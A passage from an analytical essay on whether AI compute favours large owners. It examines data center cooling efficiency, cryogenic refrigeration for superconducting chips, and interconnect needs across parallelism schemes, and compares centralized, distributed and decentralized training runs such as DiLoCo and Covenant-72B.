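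Larger sites report lower PUEs. *Mapping PUE trends by data center region, age and size* (Dietrich and Donnellan, 2025) found that 37% of sites below one megawatt had a PUE under 1.5, compared with 67% of sites above 20 megawatts. The gap may be growing. In 2023 the average PUE was 1.58 with every site counted equally and 1.47 with larger sites given more weight (Davis, 2024, *Large data centers are mostly more efficient, analysis confirms*). By 2026 the two averages were 1.52 and 1.36 (Uptime Institute, 2026, *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers*).

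Size may not be the cause, though, because large sites also tend to be newer. In North America and Europe, about two-thirds of sites no more than ten years old have a PUE under 1.5, the same share as for large sites worldwide. Only a third of sites more than 20 years old do. Climate and water use also affect PUE. *Reviewing fleet average onsite water and infrastructure energy efficiency* points out that using more water on site can often lower PUE, so an operator with a good PUE may simply have plenty of water. Still, size probably has some effect of its own. Dietrich and Donnellan say that small sites struggle to attract qualified staff and that upgrades save them too little energy to cover their cost.

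Even a large difference in PUE would have a small effect on cost. Electricity is about 7% of the annual cost in Epoch's model. A small site with a PUE of 1.6 instead of 1.14 would use 40% more electricity, which would raise its total cost by less than 3%. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour the increase would be about 5%.

The effect is larger for a firm that can't get more power. With a 50-megawatt grid connection, a hyperscaler could run 42 megawatts of computers at Epoch's default PUE of 1.2, while another owner could run 36 at the default of 1.4. But those defaults are based on who owns a site and don't measure how size affects cooling.

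Cooling equipment also accounts for only about 4% of a data center's capital cost, or $1.4 billion of the $35 billion for a gigawatt, according to Bernstein's *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*. Operators rarely publish cooling costs per megawatt for sites of different sizes, but if a small site paid 50% more per megawatt for its cooling equipment, its capital cost would rise by only about 2%.

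A large cooling plant consists mostly of repeated units, which also suggests that the saving from size is modest. Frontier, an American supercomputer, has 25 coolant distribution units in three parallel loops, according to *Co-Design Optimization for Data Center Cooling System via Digital Twin* (2026). Small owners can buy a complete plant. *Isambard-AI* (2024) describes a British supercomputer whose first 168 accelerators share a prefabricated data center with another machine. The data center's two chillers and other equipment can remove up to 711 kilowatts of heat.

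So for GPUs, cooling is an economy of scale, but a small one.

### Going back to air

A chip that gave off much less heat could make air cooling practical again, which would let a newcomer rent space in an ordinary data center. But the whole rack would have to use much less power, not just the chip. In the earlier example, putting a ten times more efficient accelerator in a server much like today's cut a rack's power from 130 kilowatts to 63, which is still a lot of heat to remove with air.

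The owner could spread the equipment across more racks. A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents fills about 650 racks today. With the better accelerator, it would draw about 41 megawatts of IT power, so it would need about 4,000 racks at 10 kilowatts each. This works only if the chips can tolerate longer links between them. The cluster would also need a large building, and only about a quarter of the sites in Dietrich and Donnellan's sample have more than 20 megawatts.

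Doing without liquid cooling would save little money. In Epoch AI's cost model, liquid cooling adds 7 to 10% to the cost of construction, which is 2 to 3% of the total cost of a site. A newcomer would benefit more from being able to use an existing hall. That would weaken the head start of firms that have built liquid-cooled halls, but only for clusters small enough to fit in an existing hall.

### Photonic and analog chips need steady temperatures

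Photonic chips may produce less heat than GPUs but be more sensitive to it. Silicon bends light slightly more as it warms, so the color that a microscopic ring on the chip responds to shifts by about 0.07 nanometers per degree. A ring that responds to a band 0.15 nanometers wide would stop responding to its intended color after warming by about two degrees. Designers therefore put a heater on each ring and continuously adjust the heater.

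Heaters draw power and add heat, but a chip needs the same number of them in a basement as at a gigawatt site, so they shouldn't give large sites much of an economy of scale. A small operator also seems able to keep the surrounding temperature steady. *First Practical Experiences Integrating Quantum Computers with HPC Resources* (2025) describes a computing center that kept the temperature of the room around a 20-qubit quantum computer within one degree over 24 hours.

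In analog memory, warming can change the conductances that represent the weights. Take the earlier matrix with rows (2, 3) and (4, 1), which turns the vector (1, 2) into (8, 6). If all four conductances rise by 5%, the chip gives (8.4, 6.3), and dividing by 1.05 corrects both numbers. If only the conductance that represents the 3 rises by 5%, the chip gives (8.3, 6), and no single factor corrects both numbers. An even temperature across the chip therefore matters more than a low one. Liquid cooling might be worth keeping to even out the temperature, even if the racks gave off little heat, but small and large sites would face much the same cost.

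### Refrigeration near absolute zero

Superconducting chips are different, because the machines that cool them become far more efficient with size. Most of these chips work at about 4 kelvin, or −269°C. Moving heat from a cold temperature T_c to a warmer one T_h takes at least this much power for each watt of heat:

(T_h − T_c) / T_c

Moving one watt of heat from 4.2 kelvin to a room at 300 kelvin takes at least about 70 watts of power. Real refrigerators need much more. *Review of Refrigeration Methods* (Radebaugh, 2020) reports that coolers with a capacity below 2 watts reach less than 1% of the ideal efficiency, while very large plants reach about 35%. *Refrigeration Systems for Quantum, Cryogenic Computing* (Holmes and Van Sciver, 2021) reports that small commercial coolers need about 5,000 watts per watt of heat removed, and that systems with up to 10 kilowatts of capacity need as little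 as 250. It also describes a gap in the market between the two, so a firm that needed 10 watts of cooling couldn't easily buy an efficient machine.

Thomas Strobridge of the US National Bureau of Standards surveyed 144 low-temperature refrigerators in *Cryogenic Refrigerators* (1974) and found that the larger ones came closer to ideal efficiency. He thought small machines might be able to match them, but that the extra equipment would cost more than the electricity it saved. In *Cryogenic Refrigeration Efficiency Over a Large Range of Temperature* (2024), Haberstroh still recommends one large central plant over several small ones.

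How much of a chip's energy advantage remains after cooling can therefore depend on the size of the refrigerator. *Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics* (Amir, 2026) reports on a superconducting memory bit with a claimed million-fold energy advantage over today's chips. By Holmes and Van Sciver's figures, that advantage would fall to about 200-fold with a small cooler and 4,000-fold with a large plant.

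For a whole cluster, we can use a design from the Belgian research center imec. *The need for sustainable hardware* (imec, 2024) projects that a stack of 100 superconducting boards could do 20 billion billion 16-bit operations per second, about as many as 20,000 H100s, and would release one kilowatt of heat at low temperature. Five stacks would match 100,000 H100s and release 5 kilowatts. The table shows the power needed to remove that heat, or ten times as much if the projection is too low.

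| Refrigeration | Watts per watt of heat | 5 kilowatts of heat | 50 kilowatts of heat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large helium plant | 250 | 1.25 MW | 12.5 MW |
| imec's assumption | 500 | 2.5 MW | 25 MW |
| Typical laboratory system | 1,000 | 5 MW | 50 MW |
| Two-watt coolers | 5,000 | 25 MW | 250 MW |

*Considerations for neuromorphic supercomputing in semiconducting and superconducting optoelectronic hardware* (2021) gives the laboratory figure. Today's equipment would draw 84 megawatts for the same computing. If imec is right about the heat, even the two-watt coolers would save power, though the cluster would need 2,500 of them. If the heat is ten times imec's figure, the two-watt coolers would use three times as much power as GPUs, but a large cooling plant would still use far less than GPUs.

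Larger plants also cost less to buy per unit of cooling. Cold Facts' *Estimating cost for components of a helium plant* quotes a formula from Green's *The Cost of Helium Refrigerators and Coolers for Superconducting Devices*:

C = 2.6 × R^0.63

C is the cost in millions of 2007 dollars and R is the cooling capacity at 4.5 kelvin in kilowatts. A 1-kilowatt plant costs $2.6 million, a 5-kilowatt plant $7.2 million and a 25-kilowatt plant about $20 million. Each kilowatt of cooling therefore costs less than a third as much in the largest plant as in the smallest. The formula excludes the cost of the long insulated pipes that distribute the helium.

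This is a much stronger economy of scale than anything in ordinary cooling, but it would help the largest owners less than it seems. The French company Air Liquide offers custom plants of up to 25 kilowatts (Air Liquide's *Tailored helium refrigerators*), and by imec's figures one plant of that size would cool the equivalent of 500,000 H100s. A site the size of Colossus 2 would need three. $7 million is also small beside the $3.8 billion that 100,000 H100-equivalents cost in the earlier example. Universities and small firms that wanted only a few watts of cooling would be the ones at a real disadvantage.

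The case for superconducting chips depends on projections. The start-up Snowcap says its chips will have about 25 times the performance per watt of today's best chips, after counting the power used for cooling (The Star's *Snowcap Compute raises $23 million for superconducting AI chips*, 2025). Great Sky, another start-up, announced in December 2026 that it would develop proof-of-concept chips with imec (Photonics Online's *Great Sky Partners With imec To Develop Next-Generation Superconducting AI Chips*). Wiring is one reason to doubt the projections, because every cable from the warm room carries heat into the cold chamber.

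### Silicon in liquid nitrogen

Ordinary silicon chips also become more efficient when cold, and liquid nitrogen, at about 77 kelvin, is much easier to produce than liquid helium. In *Status and Outlook of Cryogenic Cooling for Compute*, a presentation for the US defense research agency DARPA, Joshi (2025) considers a 5-megawatt data center whose electricity costs $4.4 million a year. If cooling made its chips 45 times as efficient, they would draw only 111 kilowatts. But removing that heat would take 18 million kilograms of liquid nitrogen a year, which would also cost $4.4 million.

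The owner could run refrigerators instead of buying nitrogen. Ladner reports in *Performance and Mass vs. Operating Temperature for Pulse Tube and Stirling Cryocoolers* that the best coolers at 80 kelvin reach about 27% of the ideal efficiency, which means they use roughly 10 watts of power to remove each watt of heat. With such coolers, the total draw of chips and cooling would be about 1.2 megawatts. If the chips were only ten times as efficient, which is closer to the gain that Joshi says cold silicon has shown, the total would be 5.6 megawatts, more than the original data center draws. The best coolers are about equally efficient at any capacity from 10 to 4,000 watts, so cold silicon would give large sites much less of an advantage than superconducting chips would.

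### Measurements still missing

For today's chips, the Uptime Institute could separate the effect of size from that of age by comparing large and small sites built in the same few years and in similar climates. It would need each site's cooling cost per megawatt as well as its PUE.

Makers of photonic and analog chips could publish the warmest cooling water, and the largest change in temperature, at which a full rack still runs a model accurately. Many supercomputer racks accept water as warm as 45°C, and in most places outside air can cool water to that temperature without a chiller. The quantum computer mentioned above needs water at 15 to 25°C. A new accelerator with the same requirement would need chillers in warm weather, which would offset some of the power it saves.

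Whether superconducting chips would save power depends on how much heat a complete system releases at 4 kelvin while it trains a model, including the heat that enters through its wires. If a system equal to 100,000 H100s released less than about 17 kilowatts, cooling it would take less power than today's equipment uses, even with the smallest coolers. Between about 17 and about 340 kilowatts, only owners of larger coolers would save power.

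## Links between chips and between sites

With today's chips, cooling gives a large site only a small advantage, but fast links may give it a bigger one, because chips that train a model together keep waiting for each other's results. No single chip can hold a frontier model. At 2 bytes each, a trillion weights take up 2 terabytes, enough to fill the memory of 25 H100s, and training needs several times more memory for gradients and other working numbers. Developers therefore split the work among many chips, and how they split it determines how fast the links must be.

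### How developers split a model

In data parallelism, each group of chips holds a complete copy of the model and processes different text. The groups average their gradients after every batch, so the copies stay identical. In pipeline parallelism, each chip holds a few of the model's layers and passes its output to the chip that holds the next layers. Tensor parallelism splits individual layers, so several chips each compute part of one matrix multiplication and then combine the results.

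We can compare the traffic using the dimensions of Pluralis-8B, a model described in *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026). It has 8.6 billion weights in 32 layers, reads sequences of 4,096 tokens (words or parts of words) and represents each token by 5,120 numbers between layers. At 2 bytes a number, a layer's output for one sequence is 4,096 × 5,120 × 2 bytes, or 42 megabytes. We assume that 16 copies of the model share a batch of 2,048 sequences, so each copy handles 128. The table shows how much data one chip (or one copy, for data parallelism) would send before the next weight update.

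| Method | Size of a message | Messages per update | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor parallelism | 42 MB | 16,384 (four per layer for each sequence) | 690 GB |
| Pipeline parallelism | 42 MB | 256 (two for each sequence) | 11 GB |
| Data parallelism | 17 GB | 1 | 17 GB |

The count of four messages per layer, two in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, comes from Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*. The usual way of combining results sends about twice as much data as the first and last rows show.

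Delay matters as well as volume. By the same count, one forward and backward pass through a model with 120 layers includes 480 tensor-parallel exchanges, and computation has to wait for each one. At 9 microseconds each, Epoch's figure for links inside a cluster, they add about 4 milliseconds. A signal takes 5 milliseconds to travel through 1,000 kilometers of fiber. Between two sites that far apart, the same exchanges would add 2.4 seconds, even over a link with unlimited capacity.

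Data parallelism tolerates distance best, because the copies of the model exchange nothing until the end of each batch. But the updates for a trillion weights, at 2 bytes each, come to 2 terabytes. One network port in Nvidia's 72-GPU rack, at 400 gigabits a second, would send that in 40 seconds, and all 72 ports together would send it in just over half a second. A typical home connection, at 100 megabits a second, would take about 44 hours. At that rate, a three-month run would complete about 50 updates, while a large model needs hundreds of thousands.

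### Racks, pods and campus networks

Links get slower as the distance between chips grows. According to Avraham and colleagues, GPUs joined by Nvidia's short-range links exchange hundreds of gigabytes a second, while the network between machines carries tens of gigabytes. Nvidia's 72-GPU rack uses the short-range links throughout. Google links each TPU directly to its neighbors in groups called pods, which hold up to 9,216 seventh-generation chips. Switches and fiber join the racks or pods in a building, and the buildings on a campus.

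Developers split the work to suit these links. They usually keep tensor parallelism inside the fastest group of chips and use data parallelism over the slower network. Falcon-180B's training run, for example, combined 64-way data, 8-way pipeline and 8-way tensor parallelism on 64 × 8 × 8 = 4,096 GPUs. DeepSeek had GPUs with slower short-range links, so it trained its V3 model without tensor parallelism and limited how many machines each token's data could be sent to.

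One large site lets the owner use whichever combination of ways to split the work suits the model. A firm with the same chips spread across a hundred buildings has fewer choices, even if it paid the same for each chip, so fast links mainly favor firms that can build a site above some minimum size. That minimum may be much smaller than a frontier cluster, because a copy of a trillion-weight model fits in a few racks and only the chips within a copy need the fastest links. Whether the copies have to be near each other depends on how rarely they can exchange updates.

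In a tightly coupled cluster, one broken chip can stop the whole run. Avraham and colleagues cite the training of Meta's largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs, which was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. At the same failure rate per chip, a run on a million chips would stop about every three minutes.

### The case for spreading out

In *Decentralized Training Looms*, Long (2024) makes the case for Pluralis Research, a start-up whose explicit goal is a publicly owned competitor to the "emerging oligopoly" of AI developers. Long argues that many small owners could together assemble far more computing than any one company. Paying contributors had already created a Bitcoin mining network that drew about 17 gigawatts on average in 2022, while the GPUs that Meta planned to own by the end of 2024 would draw 240 megawatts. Small sites could also use cheap,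 scattered power, such as landfill gas, and would not need large cooling plants. Long thinks training cost matters less than model quality, since users switch easily to whichever model is best.

The comparison with Bitcoin is out of date, because by November 2026 the AI data centers that Epoch AI tracks had 20.4 gigawatts of facility power, more than the miners used in 2022. Doing without cooling plants would also save less than Long suggests, because in Epoch's cost model all of a site's electricity, including the power for cooling, is only about 7% of its annual cost. The argument about quality is stronger, but it favors whoever can assemble the most computing, currently the large firms.

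Google gives different reasons for training across distant sites. Douillard (2026) writes in *Decoupled DiLoCo* that it lets a developer use idle chips wherever they are. A failure at one site need not stop the others, and old and new generations of chip can work on the same model. These are benefits for a firm that already owns many data centers.

### Exchanging updates less often

Both groups build on DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, which researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2023. Each site trains its own copy of the model for H steps without contacting the others. The sites then average how far their weights have moved:

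Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ_old − θ_m)

M is the number of sites, θ_old the weights they started from, and θ_m the weights that site m reached after H steps. A second optimizer uses Δ in place of a gradient to update the shared weights, which then go back to every site. With H = 500, the sites communicate 500 times less often than in ordinary data parallelism.

Sending an update only every 500 steps isn't enough for a model with a trillion weights on a home connection. If each step takes 5 seconds, 500 steps take 42 minutes, but sending the update would take 44 hours. Developers therefore compress the updates too. Streaming DiLoCo, from 2025, sends the model in pieces while training continues and uses 4-bit numbers. SparseLoCo divides the update into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sends only the 64 largest from each. Each number sent takes 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, so the site sends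 64 × 14 bits per block instead of 4,096 × 32, which is about 146 times less. The site saves what it left out and adds it to the next update.

This compression would shrink an update for a trillion weights to about 16 billion numbers of 14 bits each, which would take 36 minutes to send at 100 megabits a second. That just fits within the 42 minutes of training, though each site also has to download the other sites' updates.

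Copies of a model that train separately drift apart, and *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) notes that the resulting model gets worse as H, the number of training steps between synchronizations, grows. Using more sites also makes it worse. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that going from one site to eight has the same effect as losing a third of the computing. If that trend continued, 10,000 sites would need six times as much computing as a single cluster to train an equally good model.

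Newer results are better. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), a Google paper, describes a method in which each group of chips trains at its own pace and a central program combines the updates that have arrived. With eight groups, models of up to 9 billion weights did about as well on standard tests as models trained the ordinary way. In Google's tests, models trained with the new method averaged 64.1% accuracy, against 64.4% for ordinary training. Douillard reports that Google also trained a 12-billion-weight model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second. In a simulation with eight data centers, the method needed 0.84 gigabits a second, against 198 for ordinary training.

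Epoch's estimate of a one-third loss may therefore be too high for the newer methods. But test scores are coarse and could hide a small loss that prediction error would reveal. Papers on other successors report similar results. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) replaces exact averaging with an approximation and finds that models learn nearly as well. In *DeToNATION*, From, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) report much faster training than with full exchange, at a similar prediction error.

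Google's method also helps when chips fail. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips, eight separate groups used 88% of their capacity for useful work, compared with 58% for a single cluster that could keep running without its broken parts. The simulation assumed that each chip fails once a year, but Llama 3's training averaged one interruption per chip every 5.8 years. At that rate, the gain would be 10 to 16 percentage points instead of 30. This would still help the owner of a million chips a lot but the owner of a thousand very little, so the largest firms have a good reason to use low-communication training even inside a single site.

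### One owner with many sites

Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, distinguish distributed training from decentralized training, which people often confuse. In distributed training, one organization coordinates clusters in several places. In decentralized training, many contributors supply the computing and no central organization runs it. The same methods help with both, but only decentralized training would spread ownership.

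Large firms already do some distributed training. According to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 among nearby data center buildings, and Nvidia has tested training a 340-billion-weight model across two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart. The paper also works out a much larger example, in which 4,800 kilometers of fiber connect data centers beside 23 gas power plants in the eastern half of the United States, each with 300 to 800 megawatts to spare. Together, the data centers would have 10 gigawatts and train a model with 72 trillion weights in about 100 days.

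The design uses ordinary data parallelism, with an exchange after every batch. Each batch takes about 4.8 seconds, and Epoch AI wants the exchange to add no more than 5%. Each link carries 6 petabits (6 million gigabits) a second, and a signal needs 24 milliseconds to cover the network. With 16-bit gradients, the exchange takes

72 × 10¹² × 16 / (6 × 10¹⁵) + 0.024 ≈ 0.22 seconds

which meets the target. The network would cost about $410 million, of which $290 million is for laying fiber and $120 million for switches. That is less than 1% of what the data centers would cost to build, even before adding about $150 billion for the racks.

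Low-communication training could make the network even cheaper. If the reduction in Google's simulation held at this scale, 25 terabits a second would be enough, and a single pair of fibers can carry about 50. The owner might then rent some of the unused fiber that Kryś and colleagues mention instead of digging 4,800 kilometers of trenches. This saving is speculative because nobody has published a run anywhere near this size, but even without it, the network costs little compared with the chips.

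Epoch AI nevertheless expects firms to build larger single sites and spread out only when they can't get enough power in one place. Long links add points of failure and make it harder to save and restart a run. Each site also needs its own permits and skilled workers. A single campus is a safer investment because any training method that works across distant sites will also work on one campus, while a future method might need a single campus's faster links. Epoch thinks most sites will stay at or below a gigawatt, and that firms will prefer several sites for clusters above 10 gigawatts.

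Spreading out in this way doesn't change who owns the sites. The same firm would still have to pay for all 23, and most of them would individually rank among the largest data centers in the world today. A gigawatt power connection in one place would be less of an advantage if several smaller ones could do the same job, so a cloud company with five 200-megawatt sites could benefit. But hyperscalers also have many sites, and Kryś and colleagues expect them to adopt any decentralized method that improves on what they already use.

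### Many owners

The table lists the main large training runs carried out over the internet. The last column compares each run's total compute with Epoch's estimate for Grok 4. For runs without a published total, the comparison uses the usual rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token.

| Run | Hardware | Weights | Tokens | Computing relative to Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Up to 112 H100s at 14 participants | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 1/8,000 |
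| Consilience | Approved participants | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 1/1,700 |
| Covenant-72B | Up to 20 participants at a time, each with at least 8 B200s | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 1/1,100 |
| Orion-100B | 48 rented A100s in five data centers | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 1/760,000 |
| Pluralis-8B | 330 contributed machines, mostly with consumer GPUs | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 1/16,000 |

The strongest result is *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026), which used SparseLoCo and let anyone with the right hardware join. Participants alternated between 20 minutes of training and 70 seconds of exchanging updates, so the chips were computing 94.5% of the time. The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, while Meta's Llama 2 of about the same size scored 65.6% after training on nearly twice as much text. Covenant-72B did worse than Llama 2 on several other tests.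 Llama 2 dates from 2023, and the two models learned from different data, so we can't tell how much the slow links reduced Covenant-72B's quality.

The connections may also have been faster than the stated upload limit suggests. Lidin and colleagues give that limit as 110 megabits a second, but one compressed update for this model is about 2 gigabytes, which would take more than two minutes to upload at that speed. The figures roughly fit if the limit applied to each of a participant's eight GPUs. Each participant needed eight B200s, which together rent for about $50 an hour, so most of the public couldn't take part.

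Pipeline parallelism lets smaller machines join a training run, because each one holds only some of the model's layers. Avraham and colleagues compressed the data passing between layers about 100-fold, and machines holding the same layers averaged only 5% of their weights at a time. Their run lasted 40 days and got 63% as much training from each unit of computing as a centralized group of H100s. Its total output was small enough that fewer than 25 H100s could have done the same work, assuming they ran at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed. Pluralis admitted about 60 contributors at a time and turned many away, but only 612 internet addresses ever sent requests to join.

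Cruz's *Orion-100B* reports training across separate locations at about 65% of the speed of chips in one place. The run tested the system and did not produce a finished model. At its rate of 9,000 tokens a second, training on 2 trillion tokens, a normal amount for a model this size, would take seven years. Cruz points out that the 16 A100s needed for one copy of the model rent for $20 an hour, compared with $50 for a Covenant participant's eight B200s. But the B200s do about 3.6 times as much computing at their rated 16-bit speeds, so Orion's method lets participants join with less computing power but makes each unit of it more expensive.

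A large run can also produce a poor model. Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* called Consilience the largest distributed pre-training run at the time. In tests by Lidin and colleagues, the model scored 24.2% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%.

The amount of computing seems to limit small owners more than the links between them do. Epoch AI found in December 2025 that the largest training runs over the internet used about a thousandth of the computing behind frontier models, and Covenant-72B did not change that. Internet runs had grown 20-fold a year since 2020 and frontier runs fivefold, so they would meet in about five and a half years if both trends continued, but Epoch doubts that they will. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project yet, could have supplied about a twenty-fifth of the computing used to train Grok 4 if it had run at its peak for 100 days. A network with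 as much invested in it as Bitcoin's could pay for roughly a one-gigawatt site, enough for a frontier run in 2025. Epoch concludes that small owners could train much larger models but are unlikely to reach the frontier this decade.

Reinforcement learning may suit separate machines better, because they can generate a model's attempts at a task with little communication. For INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-weight model, the machines generating attempts used four times as much computing as those updating the weights. If frontier developers put more of their computing into this kind of training, fast links will matter for a smaller part of each run. Large firms could still afford more machines for the rest of the run.

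### What new chips would change

Optical links between chips are arriving well before optical arithmetic. Fiber already connects racks, and Nvidia has announced switches with the optical parts built in beside the switch chip. Moving the optics closer to the accelerators could extend the fast links within a rack to a whole building, because 100 meters of fiber adds only half a microsecond of delay. Developers could then use tensor parallelism across far more chips. Better optics can't provide such fast links between sites 1,000 kilometers apart, because light in fiber takes 5 milliseconds to travel that far. So better optics are likely to make large sites more useful, even though they also make links between sites cheaper.

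A small firm with one wafer-scale chip could train a modest model without building a network, because the traffic would stay on the wafer. But the 44 gigabytes of memory on Cerebras's wafer would hold less than a twentieth of a frontier model with a trillion weights. The firm would need 46 wafers to store all the weights, or a fast connection to external memory. Patel and Singh make the general point that links become central to the design once a model outgrows one chip's memory.

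Analog chips could need far more links. Storing GPT-3's weights would take 44,000 IBM chips, or about 460 for each of its 96 layers. The chips for each layer would have to combine their results, as in tensor parallelism, so they would need to be close together. Putting more memory on each chip would reduce the problem.

Even with plenty of memory, a faster accelerator spends more of its time waiting unless the links are faster too. Suppose Covenant's participants replaced their GPUs with chips ten times as fast. Their 20 minutes of training would take two minutes, but exchanging updates would still take 70 seconds, so the new chips would be computing only 63% of the time. The participants could exchange updates a tenth as often, which would reduce quality somewhat, or use a tenth as many chips and train no faster than before. On a campus, the owner could buy faster switches instead.

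The links inside a rack would probably not work with a new kind of chip, because Nvidia designed them for its own. The maker of a new accelerator would have to supply equally good links, which could be hard for a start-up. Fiber between buildings and between sites would keep its value. Low-communication training could also make it easier for existing owners to change chips. In one of Google's tests, groups with two generations of TPU trained a model together without the faster groups waiting for the slower ones, and the model did as well as when they waited. If the same worked for GPUs and photonic chips, an owner could add the new chips one hall at a time and use both kinds in the same training run. The photonic chips would have to train accurately enough, and nobody has tried this combination.

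### A fair comparison of one site and many

A developer could measure how much a single site still matters by training a model of at least 100 billion weights several times, with the same data and the same kind of chip. One run would use a single cluster, and the others would split the chips among eight sites and then 64, connected by slower links. Every run would stop at the same prediction error, and the developer would report each run's chip-hours and total cost. If the 64-site run needed only a few percent more of both than the single cluster, fast links would no longer be a strong reason to build one large site. If it needed twice as much, a single site would still be much cheaper.

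Independent owners could show that many of them together can gather enough computing by finishing a model trained with, say, a tenth of the computing in the largest run of the same year, at a known price per unit. Makers of new accelerators could help by training a model too large for one chip and reporting how much training slows as they reduce the speed of the links between chips. A chip that kept most of its speed over ordinary internet connections would help small owners pool their machines, while one that needed a faster network than today's GPUs do would favor the owners of large sites.
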